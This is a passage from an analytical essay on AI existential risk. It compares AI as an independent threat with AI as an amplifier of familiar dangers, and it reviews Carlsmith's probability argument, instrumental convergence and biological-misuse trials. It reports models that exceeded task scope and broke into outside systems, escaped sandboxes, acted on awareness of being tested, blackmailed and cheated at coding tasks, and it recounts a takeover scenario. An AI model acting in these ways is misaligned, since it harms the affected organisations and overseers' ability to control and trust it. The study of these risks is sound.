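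The terrorist's case changes if he loses control of the system. Suppose a man asks an AI system to make him ruler of his country, and the system kills everyone in pursuit of some other goal. Rob Bensinger considered such a case in the discussion under Krueger (2023), *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He grouped it with accidents, because what the man wanted makes no difference if he can't achieve it. By the same reasoning, the case counts as an independent threat, even though a person with bad intentions started it.

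When an AI agent starts a war, whether it counts as an independent threat or an amplifier depends on whether the war serves the agent's plan. Rendall and colleagues cite a scenario by Lukas Gloor in which an AI system sends copies of its code to governments with little to lose and promises to help them dominate the world. If those governments refused, the system would presumably try something else. A military system that mistakes an exercise for an attack and recommends a launch has no such plan, and its error resembles the false alarms that radar operators faced long before modern AI. Officers can prevent the mistaken war by distrusting the warning and waiting, but a system with a plan would remain dangerous after they refused to fight.

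Rendall and colleagues also analyse the race for AI, chiefly between the United States and China. They see three dangers in it: a rival may get ahead, the competition may lead to war, and both sides may lose control of what they build. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third is new. They doubt that either country would attack a nuclear power to stop research that looked harmless. But leaders might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if they thought a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a likely place for a crisis.

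AI could help cause a war without taking part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how a state might fear that AI will let its enemy find its submarines and mobile missiles, and so use these weapons early in a crisis to avoid losing them. Even a mistaken fear could be enough, so this danger depends more on what governments believe AI can do than on what it can do. The same race would also raise *a* by encouraging developers to neglect safety.

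The means of killing can't settle whether AI is an independent threat or an amplifier, because an AI system could take control using only known weapons. Chin illustrates a sudden loss of control with a fictional superintelligence that makes biological weapons and builds drones. He compares this to the 1973 coup in Chile, when the country's own armed forces overthrew its elected government. The important change was in who commanded the force. In the formula, an AI takeover that uses biological weapons belongs in *a*, and counting it under plague as well would count the same deaths twice.

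The slow decay of institutions fits neither position well. Chin describes a path in which AI takes over people's work and they can no longer earn a living or control their own lives, though each system may do exactly what its owner asks. If the decay makes governments so weak or so frightened that they stumble into nuclear war, AI has amplified a known danger. If people stay alive but permanently lose power to automated institutions, no familiar catastrophe has killed them, and the danger would not have existed without AI, yet no AI system set out to take over. This is close to what Benjamin Boudreaux feared on the RAND panel. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing decisions to machines is not permanent disempowerment as long as people can still replace the machines or take the decisions back, so anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why people could do neither.

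### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Readers can easily confuse the distinction between an independent threat and an amplifier with the one Kasirzadeh (2024) draws between *decisive* and *accumulative* risk in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a superintelligence, ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions caused by AI gradually weaken society until an event it could otherwise have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

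Her main illustration is set in 2040. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake video has made public debate almost impossible, surveillance is everywhere and the world economy has split into rival blocs. None of these problems looked like a threat to humanity when it appeared. Attackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash and riots follow. People who no longer trust any source of news cannot cooperate to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

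Kasirzadeh identifies three differences between the two paths. A decisive catastrophe starts from one superintelligence that reaches every important system, and it accelerates in one direction because nothing counteracts it. An accumulative catastrophe starts from many AI systems that each affect only part of society, and the damage builds up as the parts interact.

She also answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. That is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread widely, but a weaker reason to expect that nobody could ever rebuild, since the pandemic disrupted the whole world, which then recovered.

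Kasirzadeh's distinction is about whether a catastrophe develops suddenly or gradually. The distinction between an independent threat and an amplifier is about whose conduct causes the catastrophe and whether the danger would exist without AI. Either kind of threat can be sudden or gradual. A superintelligence that attacks without warning is a sudden independent threat, and AI systems that quietly acquire money and influence for decades would be a gradual one. A terrorist who releases a virus made with AI's help causes a sudden catastrophe that AI amplified, and Kasirzadeh's world of 2040 reaches a similar end gradually. Finding a sudden takeover implausible therefore doesn't rule out AI as an independent threat.

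Even whether an event counts as sudden or gradual depends on when the account of it begins. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and rebounded in less than half an hour, briefly erasing almost a trillion dollars of market value. Chin uses this "flash crash" as a precedent for gradual loss of control. One very large sell order set off selling by automated traders, and prices fell in minutes, but the market had taken years to become so dependent on those traders.

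### Whether the labels are useful

Many cases fall between the positions, so a critic might call the labels useless. Krueger, an AI safety researcher, made a similar complaint about "accident" and "misuse". He thinks most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. Hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. Calling the result an accident makes it sound unforeseeable, and calling it misuse suggests that someone intended harm. He observes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky's stories, in which a superintelligence kills everyone, feature races between developers and teams that talk themselves into cutting corners.

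In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, though commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that too much braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Classifying the crash as a failure of only the machine or only the engineers would leave out the pressure that made it more likely.

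Steven Byrnes, another commenter on Krueger's post, replied that it is still worth distinguishing an AI system that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on from one that does so because they wanted it to. In his experience, newcomers keep assuming that any warning about AI must be about bad people, however often he says otherwise. Krueger answered that people should then spell out what they mean. Answering the three questions does that for each case, and still lets us blame careless developers for harm that nobody intended.

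The answers also point to different remedies, even where the cases overlap. Chin lists measures against deliberate misuse, such as verifying customers' identities and disrupting malicious users. For dangers from AI systems themselves, he lists developing AI that does not act as an agent and making agents' activities visible to people. To prevent a race from ending in war, he looks mainly to relations between governments. Kasirzadeh also proposes a different remedy for each kind of risk. She wants central, international control of advanced AI for decisive risks, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of bodies that monitor different parts of society and share their findings for accumulative risks.

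A remedy for one danger can fail to reduce another or make it worse. Sienicki and Sienicki note that following instructions correctly does not prevent harm when the instructions are harmful. An AI system that always obeyed its user would remove most of the risk in *a*, but it would also obey a terrorist, so *m* could rise. Checking every customer would prevent the terrorist from using the system, but would not stop a system that acted against the wishes of all its users.

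## The argument that AI is an independent threat

People who see AI as an independent threat need a reason to think that *a*, the chance that AI systems cause an existential catastrophe by their own conduct, is more than negligible. Most of them rely on some version of this argument:

1. People will build AI far more capable than themselves.
2. It will pursue goals over long periods.
3. Some of those goals will conflict with ours.
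4. People will fail to notice the conflict or fail to correct it.
5. Such systems could take control from people.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divides the argument into six steps, estimates the probability of each and arrives at about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defends a far more confident version of the argument. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a shorter statement of the case that Yudkowsky and Soares helped to write, concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

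Someone who halves the probability of one premise only halves the probability of the conclusion. A sceptic whose estimate is far below 1% must therefore be almost certain that one premise is false, or have serious doubts about several.

### More capable than people

Carlsmith's version of this premise requires only AI that outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. He sees no reason for progress to stop at the human level, because the human brain has limits that machines lack. It must fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor runs through about two billion cycles a second. Bensinger and colleagues add that computers have tended to pass the human level quickly. In the board game Go, AI went within a year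 from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

Steven Pinker disputes the idea of intelligence behind such comparisons. Pinker (2026) declined Scott Alexander's September 2026 challenge to a public debate, calling such debates a spectator sport, and set out his objections in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. Alexander (2026) quoted and answered them in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker's first objection is that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power and extrapolate it from animals, through dull and clever humans, to an AI that knows everything. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it is limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can get only by observing and experimenting.

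Alexander answers that his argument needs no theory of intelligence. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will surpass humans. He accepts that progress will eventually level off but knows of no good argument that it will do so at the human level. He also recalls a 2022 argument in which both took part, over whether larger models would learn to work out how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds one. Pinker guessed that they would not, but GPT-4 could do it. An unreleased OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of flowing fluids.

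Alexander also argues that intelligence is general. Psychologists have found that rats, like people, tend to do well on many cognitive tasks if they do well on one. Across generations of AI, the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

This settles whether AI will keep improving, which Pinker has been wrong about several times, but it does less to answer his point about knowledge. Mathematics needs no experiments, so a proof about fluids shows little about how well AI can learn facts that nobody has yet observed. No matter how well it reasons, a system needs a trial to find out exactly how a new virus will behave in human lungs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is more relevant here because it reports that the new models designed three working electronic devices from scratch.

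The need for experiments would also slow an AI system's progress more than cap it, and human scientists face the same need. An AI system would not have to know everything to be dangerous. It would only have to know more than its opponents, and it might not need even that. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes a future in which millions of AI systems, each about as able as a person, control much of the economy and many weapons. Pinker's objection is strong against an all-knowing machine but barely weakens Carlsmith's version of the premise.

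Pinker (2026) continued the exchange in late November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens with the ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write. In it, an AI system waits until people trust it, gives them cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, and then kills them with a dozen biological weapons in 2030 because they are in its way. Pinker contrasts this with the odds Alexander has given for extinction, which range from one in five to one in three. A story this detailed is very unlikely to come true as written, but the argument that AI is an independent threat depends on whether a capable system would want to do anything of the kind, not on the date or the weapons.

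### Goals that last

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems with two particular properties, because a chatbot that only answers questions does not threaten human control of the world, however clever its answers are. *Agentic planning* means that the system uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. *Strategic awareness* means that this model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what the system would gain from power over people. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats goal-directedness as a separate claim and defines it as pursuing goals consistently over long periods.

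Today's systems still have trouble with long projects. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had managed before, but it occasionally misread detailed instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. METR judged it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The next generation, Claude Mythos 5.2, had arrived by the autumn. In an assessment that Anthropic could review and edit before publication, METR (2026) called it a substantial step up on tasks with checkable results, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

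These findings concern reliability: a system that chases the wrong measure of success for three days is still pursuing a goal, though badly. Companies are working to remove this weakness because customers will pay more for a system that can finish a month's work than for one that needs supervision every hour. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add that competition pushes even reluctant firms to let AI make more decisions. A firm that wants people to approve every decision will be slower and more expensive than a rival that lets AI decide, so it may have to give up the approvals or lose its market.

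More fundamentally, Thorstad (2026) notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that many arguments about AI assume agents that have goals and optimise them, which may not describe real systems well. Carlsmith had tried to avoid this assumption. His argument needs only systems that plan towards something and keep pursuing it, and developers are trying to build those.

### Goals that conflict with ours

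Yudkowsky and Soares rest their argument mainly on the premise that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Engineers train an AI system by adjusting the numbers inside a neural network until its behaviour scores well. They do not write its motives, and many different motives could produce the same good behaviour. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares training to natural selection. Someone watching our ancestors evolve could not easily have predicted that humans would love ice cream, and Yudkowsky and Soares think a mature AI's preferences will be just as hard to foresee. They argue that once such an AI became more powerful than people, it would kill them as a side effect of getting what it wanted.

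The best-known rebuttal is by three founders of Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that the book offers theory without evidence. The book's main chapter on the subject contains a dialogue between two aliens, a series of vignettes about an imaginary AI company, and almost no research on real models. An online appendix does list real cases, including models that resorted to blackmail or cheated on coding tasks and a chatbot that praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are rare cases of human vices, so they count against the claim that AI has alien drives.

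They also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can act only on the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think upbringing is a better comparison. A child raised where everybody considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably come to think so too.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that friendly behaviour tells us little about an AI's motives, because developers trained the system until it behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that, by the same reasoning, we should suspect a colleague who brings cookies to the office of poisoning them. But we have long experience of colleagues, and nobody has spent months rewarding this one for seeming generous, which weakens the comparison. Barnett and colleagues are right, however, that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is hard to test,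 because it is compatible with kind behaviour from every system too weak to defeat us. Their own view is only partly easier to test. Its predictions about each new generation of models can fail, but nobody can yet observe how a system behaves when it could defeat us.

One commenter on the essay replied that some dangerous behaviour cannot appear until a model is capable enough to carry it out, so its absence in today's models proves little. Another thought the dispute over alien motives was beside the point, because a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences would also be dangerous. Conversely, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that an AI with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If Carlsmith and the second commenter are both right, the danger depends mainly on whether an AI would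 stay within its instructions when it could gain a great deal by ignoring them, and hardly at all on whether its motives resemble ours.

Many writers think an AI would not need a harmful goal to seek power, because of the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which Nick Bostrom popularized. According to the thesis, a few things, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any goal. An AI could therefore seek power whether it wanted to cure cancer or prove theorems.

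The AI researcher Alexander Turner and his colleagues supported the idea with a theorem in 2021. In a simplified example, an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which lets it choose among three others. If we assign values to the four outcomes at random, the best one requires the agent to keep running in three cases out of four. Most possible goals therefore favour keeping options open. But developers do not pick goals at random, and they can reward a system for accepting shutdown.

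Thorstad argues that neither the theorem nor the informal arguments prove enough. He distinguishes three claims:

- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many agents would therefore pursue power.
- Many agents would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

The argument needs the last claim, but most of the evidence supports only the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. For the same reason, proving that an AI's goals differ slightly from ours is not enough to show that it would threaten humanity. An AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned in a strict sense but harmless. To threaten humanity, an AI would have to care far too little about whether people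 keep control, or care about something else so much that it outweighed everything.

Thorstad concedes that training goes wrong in small ways. Developers rewarded one agent for leaving few tomato plants visibly dry, and it put a bucket over its head so that it could not see them. Another agent learned to collect keys when it should have used them to open chests. But those were simple systems, and modern language models understand much more about what people mean. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence trying to cure cancer. It said no and gave the right moral reasons.

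That test shows that the model can give the right answer when asked. It is weak evidence of what a model would do in the middle of a long task, when a forbidden step would help and nobody has asked about ethics. Even so, Thorstad has found the largest gap in the argument. Researchers have many examples of AI systems that pursue the wrong goal, but none of a system that would disempower humanity to achieve it.

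### Noticing and correcting the problem

Even if some systems do have dangerous goals, Barnett and colleagues expect people to find out in time and fix the systems, as engineers did with cars, planes and electricity. Language models became much better at following instructions between OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-5, without help from a grand theory of alignment. OpenAI released each version, saw what went wrong and corrected it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call a popular form of this objection the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument.

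Yudkowsky and Soares reply that trial and error works only while people survive the errors. They divide the future into a period before AI can kill us, when engineers can test their ideas, and a period after, when those ideas must already work. Nobody can run the decisive test beforehand, so engineers get only one attempt that matters. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the two periods will be so sharply divided. They point out that Microsoft is already too powerful for anyone simply to switch off, yet could not come close to conquering the world. They argue that AI systems will spend a long time in a similar position, able to cause trouble but not to take over, and that people will learn from the trouble.

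A long middle period would help much less if AI systems could tell when people were watching, because their behaviour during it might not match their behaviour later. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines what Anthropic has disclosed about this. In its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the company used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge then scored each transcript. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings linked the model's awareness of being in a test to a concrete choice it made. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. Anthropic did not estimate how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

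### The testing incidents of 2026

The best evidence about the behaviour of capable models comes from the break-ins that AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026. OpenAI said that a combination of its models, including the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger one still in testing, had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations. Veiga reports that Meta disclosed a similar case in early August.

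The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own account that month. In a security exercise, it had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

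People had removed some of the usual barriers. In the British exercise, testers had deliberately enabled internet access, as was then the institute's normal practice, and the safeguards on Anthropic's general releases were off. According to Veiga, some observers made a similar point about the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures. One run in five is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often the public version of the model misbehaves. The missing barriers matter less when judging the model's inclinations, because a barrier that blocks hacking also hides whether a model would overstep its task without it. Similar conditions also exist outside tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the following generation says that the company gives vetted individuals and organisations a version with more permissive safeguards.

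Some writers attribute these events solely to poor security. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) responds to another case, in which an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. He argues that the real danger is mundane and that the companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes it worse. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) objects to using instrumental convergence to explain the Hugging Face break-in because he finds the concept too vague to have predicted anything.

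The British case gives moderate support to the third premise. While carrying out a task, Mythos 5 did things that nobody had asked for and that its developers did not want, which is how trouble would begin under this argument. The case does not show a model seeking lasting power, since Mythos 5 was trying to complete an exercise. As for the fourth premise, people noticed the behaviour and responded. AISI no longer enables internet access by default, and Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures.

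Newer models do better in tests of this kind. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2 was less inclined to leave its test environment, or *sandbox*, in Anthropic's controlled tests. The model was also better at finding software flaws, so weaker hacking skills alone do not explain the improvement.

Barnett and colleagues would predict this pattern, in which a fault appears, engineers work on it and the next version improves. But Mythos 5.2 is also the model whose choices are most often affected by its awareness of tests. This makes the improvement less reassuring, because a model can learn to behave well in tests without learning to behave well elsewhere.

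### Taking control

Defenders of the last premise often start with other species, such as chimpanzees, which are stronger than humans but depend on us for their future, apparently because we are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. A human without education or help would fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so much of our power comes from culture and tools. People will also influence how AI develops, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

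Carlsmith worries more that a power-seeking AI of this kind would work against the people trying to stop it, and might do so more intelligently than they could. Contamination from a nuclear accident, by contrast, is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

Pinker doubts that AI could do without people. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical review of his exchange with Alexander, reports that he regards AI's dependence on chips and electricity supplied by people as insurance against an apocalypse. Alexander expects people to hand over the power themselves. An AI that destroyed the workforce running its power stations would soon fail, so Pinker's objection is strong against a takeover in the next few years but weak against one by a system that waits until it can supply itself. The AI in *AI 2027*, for example, covers the prairies with factories and solar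 panels before it attacks anyone.

Growiec and Prettner explain why people might fail to stop such a transfer. In their account, each firm cuts costs by giving AI a little more authority, and these decisions add up across the economy until people can no longer reverse them. They also expect control to become concentrated because a company can copy software, unlike a human mind, at almost no cost and run it on all the hardware it owns, so a small lead by one system could grow into dominance. Their argument is about incentives and does not show when the transfer would happen. It also assumes that AI outperforms people at every economically valuable task, which no present system does.

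The International AI Safety Report 2026, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, considered how close that danger is. According to Veiga's summary, current systems show early signs of some of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. The experts called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous". The report came out in February, before the summer's disclosures, which do not contradict it. Breaking into a company's servers is one ability a takeover would require. Another is resisting everyone who then tried to shut the system down, and nothing in the incidents suggests that a model can do that. It is a separate question whether a system that won control would then kill everyone.

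### How the framing changes the number

Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of his six steps to get one overall probability. Each figure in the table is the probability of that step if all the earlier steps come true.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI that plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
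| Building systems that never seek unintended power is much harder than building attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do great damage, of over a trillion dollars | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each of the six probabilities is at least 40%, but their product is only about one in twenty. Multiplying them is partly sound, because every step has to happen, but the result is sensitive to how many steps the argument is divided into. Six steps at 60% each give 4.7%, while ten give 0.6%. Dividing a claim into smaller claims should make each of them more probable, but people who estimate these probabilities may not raise their figures enough.

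People may also forget that each step's probability should assume the earlier steps have happened. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage against everyone's wishes, safety methods have probably failed badly, and further failure is more likely than it seems today. Multiplying estimates that ignore this gives a figure that is too low.

Cappelen and colleagues start from the other end. They ask how humanity might survive for the next few thousand years and find four main ways:

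- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers prevent anyone from building AI powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research.
- *Alignment*: powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
- *Oversight*: some AI has dangerous goals, but people reliably detect and disable it.

Humanity survives if any one of these works, so destruction requires all four to fail. Proponents of this argument give a reason to doubt each one. AI is attracting so much money and talent that a technical plateau is unlikely. A ban would need agreement among countries and companies that could each gain by breaking it. AI systems and people may compete for scarce resources, and people's plans to control AI are another source of conflict. Oversight has to become more reliable as AI becomes more powerful, but there are limits to how reliable people can make it.

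If each of the four safeguards has an 80% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.8 to the fourth power, or 41%. If each chance of failure is 50%, it is about 6%. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. To match that figure, each safeguard would need about a 75% chance of holding even after all the earlier ones had failed. A sceptic can believe this, but has to explain which safeguards are that reliable and why.

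The two calculations use the same arithmetic, though they look like opposites. Carlsmith's steps can be regrouped as failures of the four safeguards. His first step is the failure of the technical plateau, at 65%, and his second is roughly the failure of any ban, at 80%. His third and fourth together are the failure of alignment, at 26%, and his fifth is the failure of oversight, at 40%. Multiplying these together and by his final 95% still gives about 5%. The two calculations give different numbers because people answer differently when asked "Will this disaster happen?" than when asked "What will prevent it?" The first question puts the burden of proof on the person predicting disaster, and Cappelen and colleagues say they want to move it to the sceptics.

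Each framing also leaves something out. Carlsmith's total covers only disasters before 2070 in which AI seeks power because of problems with its objectives. It excludes terrorists and wars, so it is a low estimate of the total risk from AI even if every step is right. The survival framing can omit some ways of surviving. Several partly successful safeguards might be enough together, or some AI systems might help to contain others. It also covers a very long period and a wider range of outcomes, since Cappelen and colleagues count a drastic, lasting fall in population, or a loss of people's ability to direct their own lives, as failing to survive. A person could therefore accept both 5% for Carlsmith's question and 40% for theirs without contradiction.

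By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10%. Progress in AI since then has made his first two steps much harder to doubt. If both are set to 100% and the other four keep their 2021 values, multiplying all six gives just under 10%. Nearly all the remaining disagreement is then about whether AI's goals will conflict dangerously with ours and whether people will correct the problem in time, which are the steps where the evidence is thinnest.

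## The argument that AI amplifies familiar dangers

People who see AI as an amplifier can leave open what AI systems will want, because their argument is mainly about what people will do with them:

1. For the coming decades, people and states will direct AI.
2. The worst harms will come through hazards that already exist, such as disease, cyber attack and nuclear war.
3. AI makes these hazards more likely, gives more people the means to cause them, or makes them more severe.
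4. The hazards and the people behind them therefore deserve most of the attention.

The third premise is compatible with AI being an independent threat, so it can't support the conclusion alone. A government that accepted the premise might still spend more on controlling AI systems than on vaccines if it expected people to lose control of those systems soon. The argument therefore depends heavily on the words "for the coming decades".

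### Who makes the argument

The most detailed recent version of this argument is the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops attended by more than 300 people. It treats risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat covers who might cause harm and what they can do, vulnerability the weak points they could exploit, and consequence the resulting damage. Polio vaccination, for example, lowered the risk by sharply reducing people's vulnerability, although the virus still exists.

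AI could raise all three factors at once, and the increases would multiply, as in the earlier example of three weakened layers of defence. The federation warns that its formula is only a rule of thumb, because attackers adapt to defences and the three factors affect one another.

The federation describes AI as primarily a "capability multiplier" that is "not currently creating entirely new categories of harm". It also discusses AI systems that might one day become threats themselves, so it accepts the first premise as a description of the present without committing to it as a forecast. The Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 letter that called for a pause in AI development, funded this work, so the amplifier view is not confined to people who want AI to proceed unhindered.

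Critics who put present harms first are more dismissive of AI as an independent threat. In the 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely but accept that people could cause mass death by misusing AI that is not superintelligent. Their example is the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which was only a taped set of conditions for exploding bombs. They would prefer governments to work on surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers. They argue that governments can pass only a limited number of laws a year, and that we already spend little on deflecting asteroids because other problems are more pressing.

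Swoboda and colleagues call this the Distraction Argument. Attention is limited, but some policies serve both the goal of preventing a rogue AI and that of reducing more familiar dangers. Richards and colleagues themselves say, for example, that AI should stay out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons. Their example of a conflict between these goals is more persuasive. Restricting the public release of AI models might help prevent a rogue system, but could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

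These critics and the federation agree that people are the main danger, but they would spend money differently. A vaccine stockpile, for example, does little to address concerns about facial recognition. Brookings is closer to the middle. It wants most effort to go to urgent harms, but it regards existential risk as a problem that developers must eventually solve if they want to build generally intelligent systems.

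One can also accept that AI amplifies other dangers without accepting the argument's conclusion. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, warns in its guide *Catastrophic AI misuse* that AI could speed up the invention of weapons so much that institutions can't adapt in time. But it treats this as one of several pressing problems and thinks that AI able to match people at most tasks could arrive soon.

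### Biological misuse

AI could help someone make a biological weapon by giving advice that once had to come from a trained colleague. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 73% of the AI researchers asked had substantial or extreme concern that AI would let dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, according to 80,000 Hours.

AI models do very well on biology tests. In a February 2026 post, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on multi-step tasks using software tools, and leading models matched or beat human experts. In a separate laboratory check, a model wrote a working procedure for a liquid-handling robot, so AI may not always need a person skilled in lab work.

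Finding out what AI enables a beginner to do is harder. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had the internet and leading AI models, with the developers' filters for dangerous requests turned off. The rest had only the internet. Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

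Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which means AI might have cut a beginner's chances by three quarters or more than doubled them. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though this estimate was also uncertain. The AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

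AI helped novices much more with work on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on such tasks as novices with only the internet. This study was smaller, with 57 novices according to the comparison of trials in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

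Many people explain the difference by *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that comes only from practice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) identifies another cause from the trial's transcripts, which show that the models often gave the beginners wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the trial may understate what a beginner could do now. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) adds that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection. Both analyses involve the same organisation, SecureBio, and neither is a substitute for a new trial using current models.

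Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that a person with university training in biology can ask more precise questions and spot bad answers. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more for existential risk and will come first. In 2026, Anthropic tested whether its model helped biologists with doctorates or equivalent experience. Among the 33 participants, those with the model scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, though none of the plans was fully workable. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that in September the company blocked scientists whose use of its models could have helped develop biological weapons.

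This evidence mainly shows that AI widens access, and it is stronger for trained people than for beginners. Wider access makes an attack more likely only if some of the people who gain it want to carry one out, which no laboratory trial can measure. Hardly any public evidence shows that AI would make an attack more severe, and some shows that current models still have limits. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports a warning from the head of Britain's domestic security service, along with government tests in which models answered biology questions better than before but struggled to complete a genetic design from start to finish.

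If AI doubled the number of people who could make a known virus, the risk of an existential catastrophe might rise by much less, because a known virus may be unable to cause one. The risk could rise a great deal if AI helped a few experts design something far worse, even if the number of capable people hardly changed.

### Cyber attack

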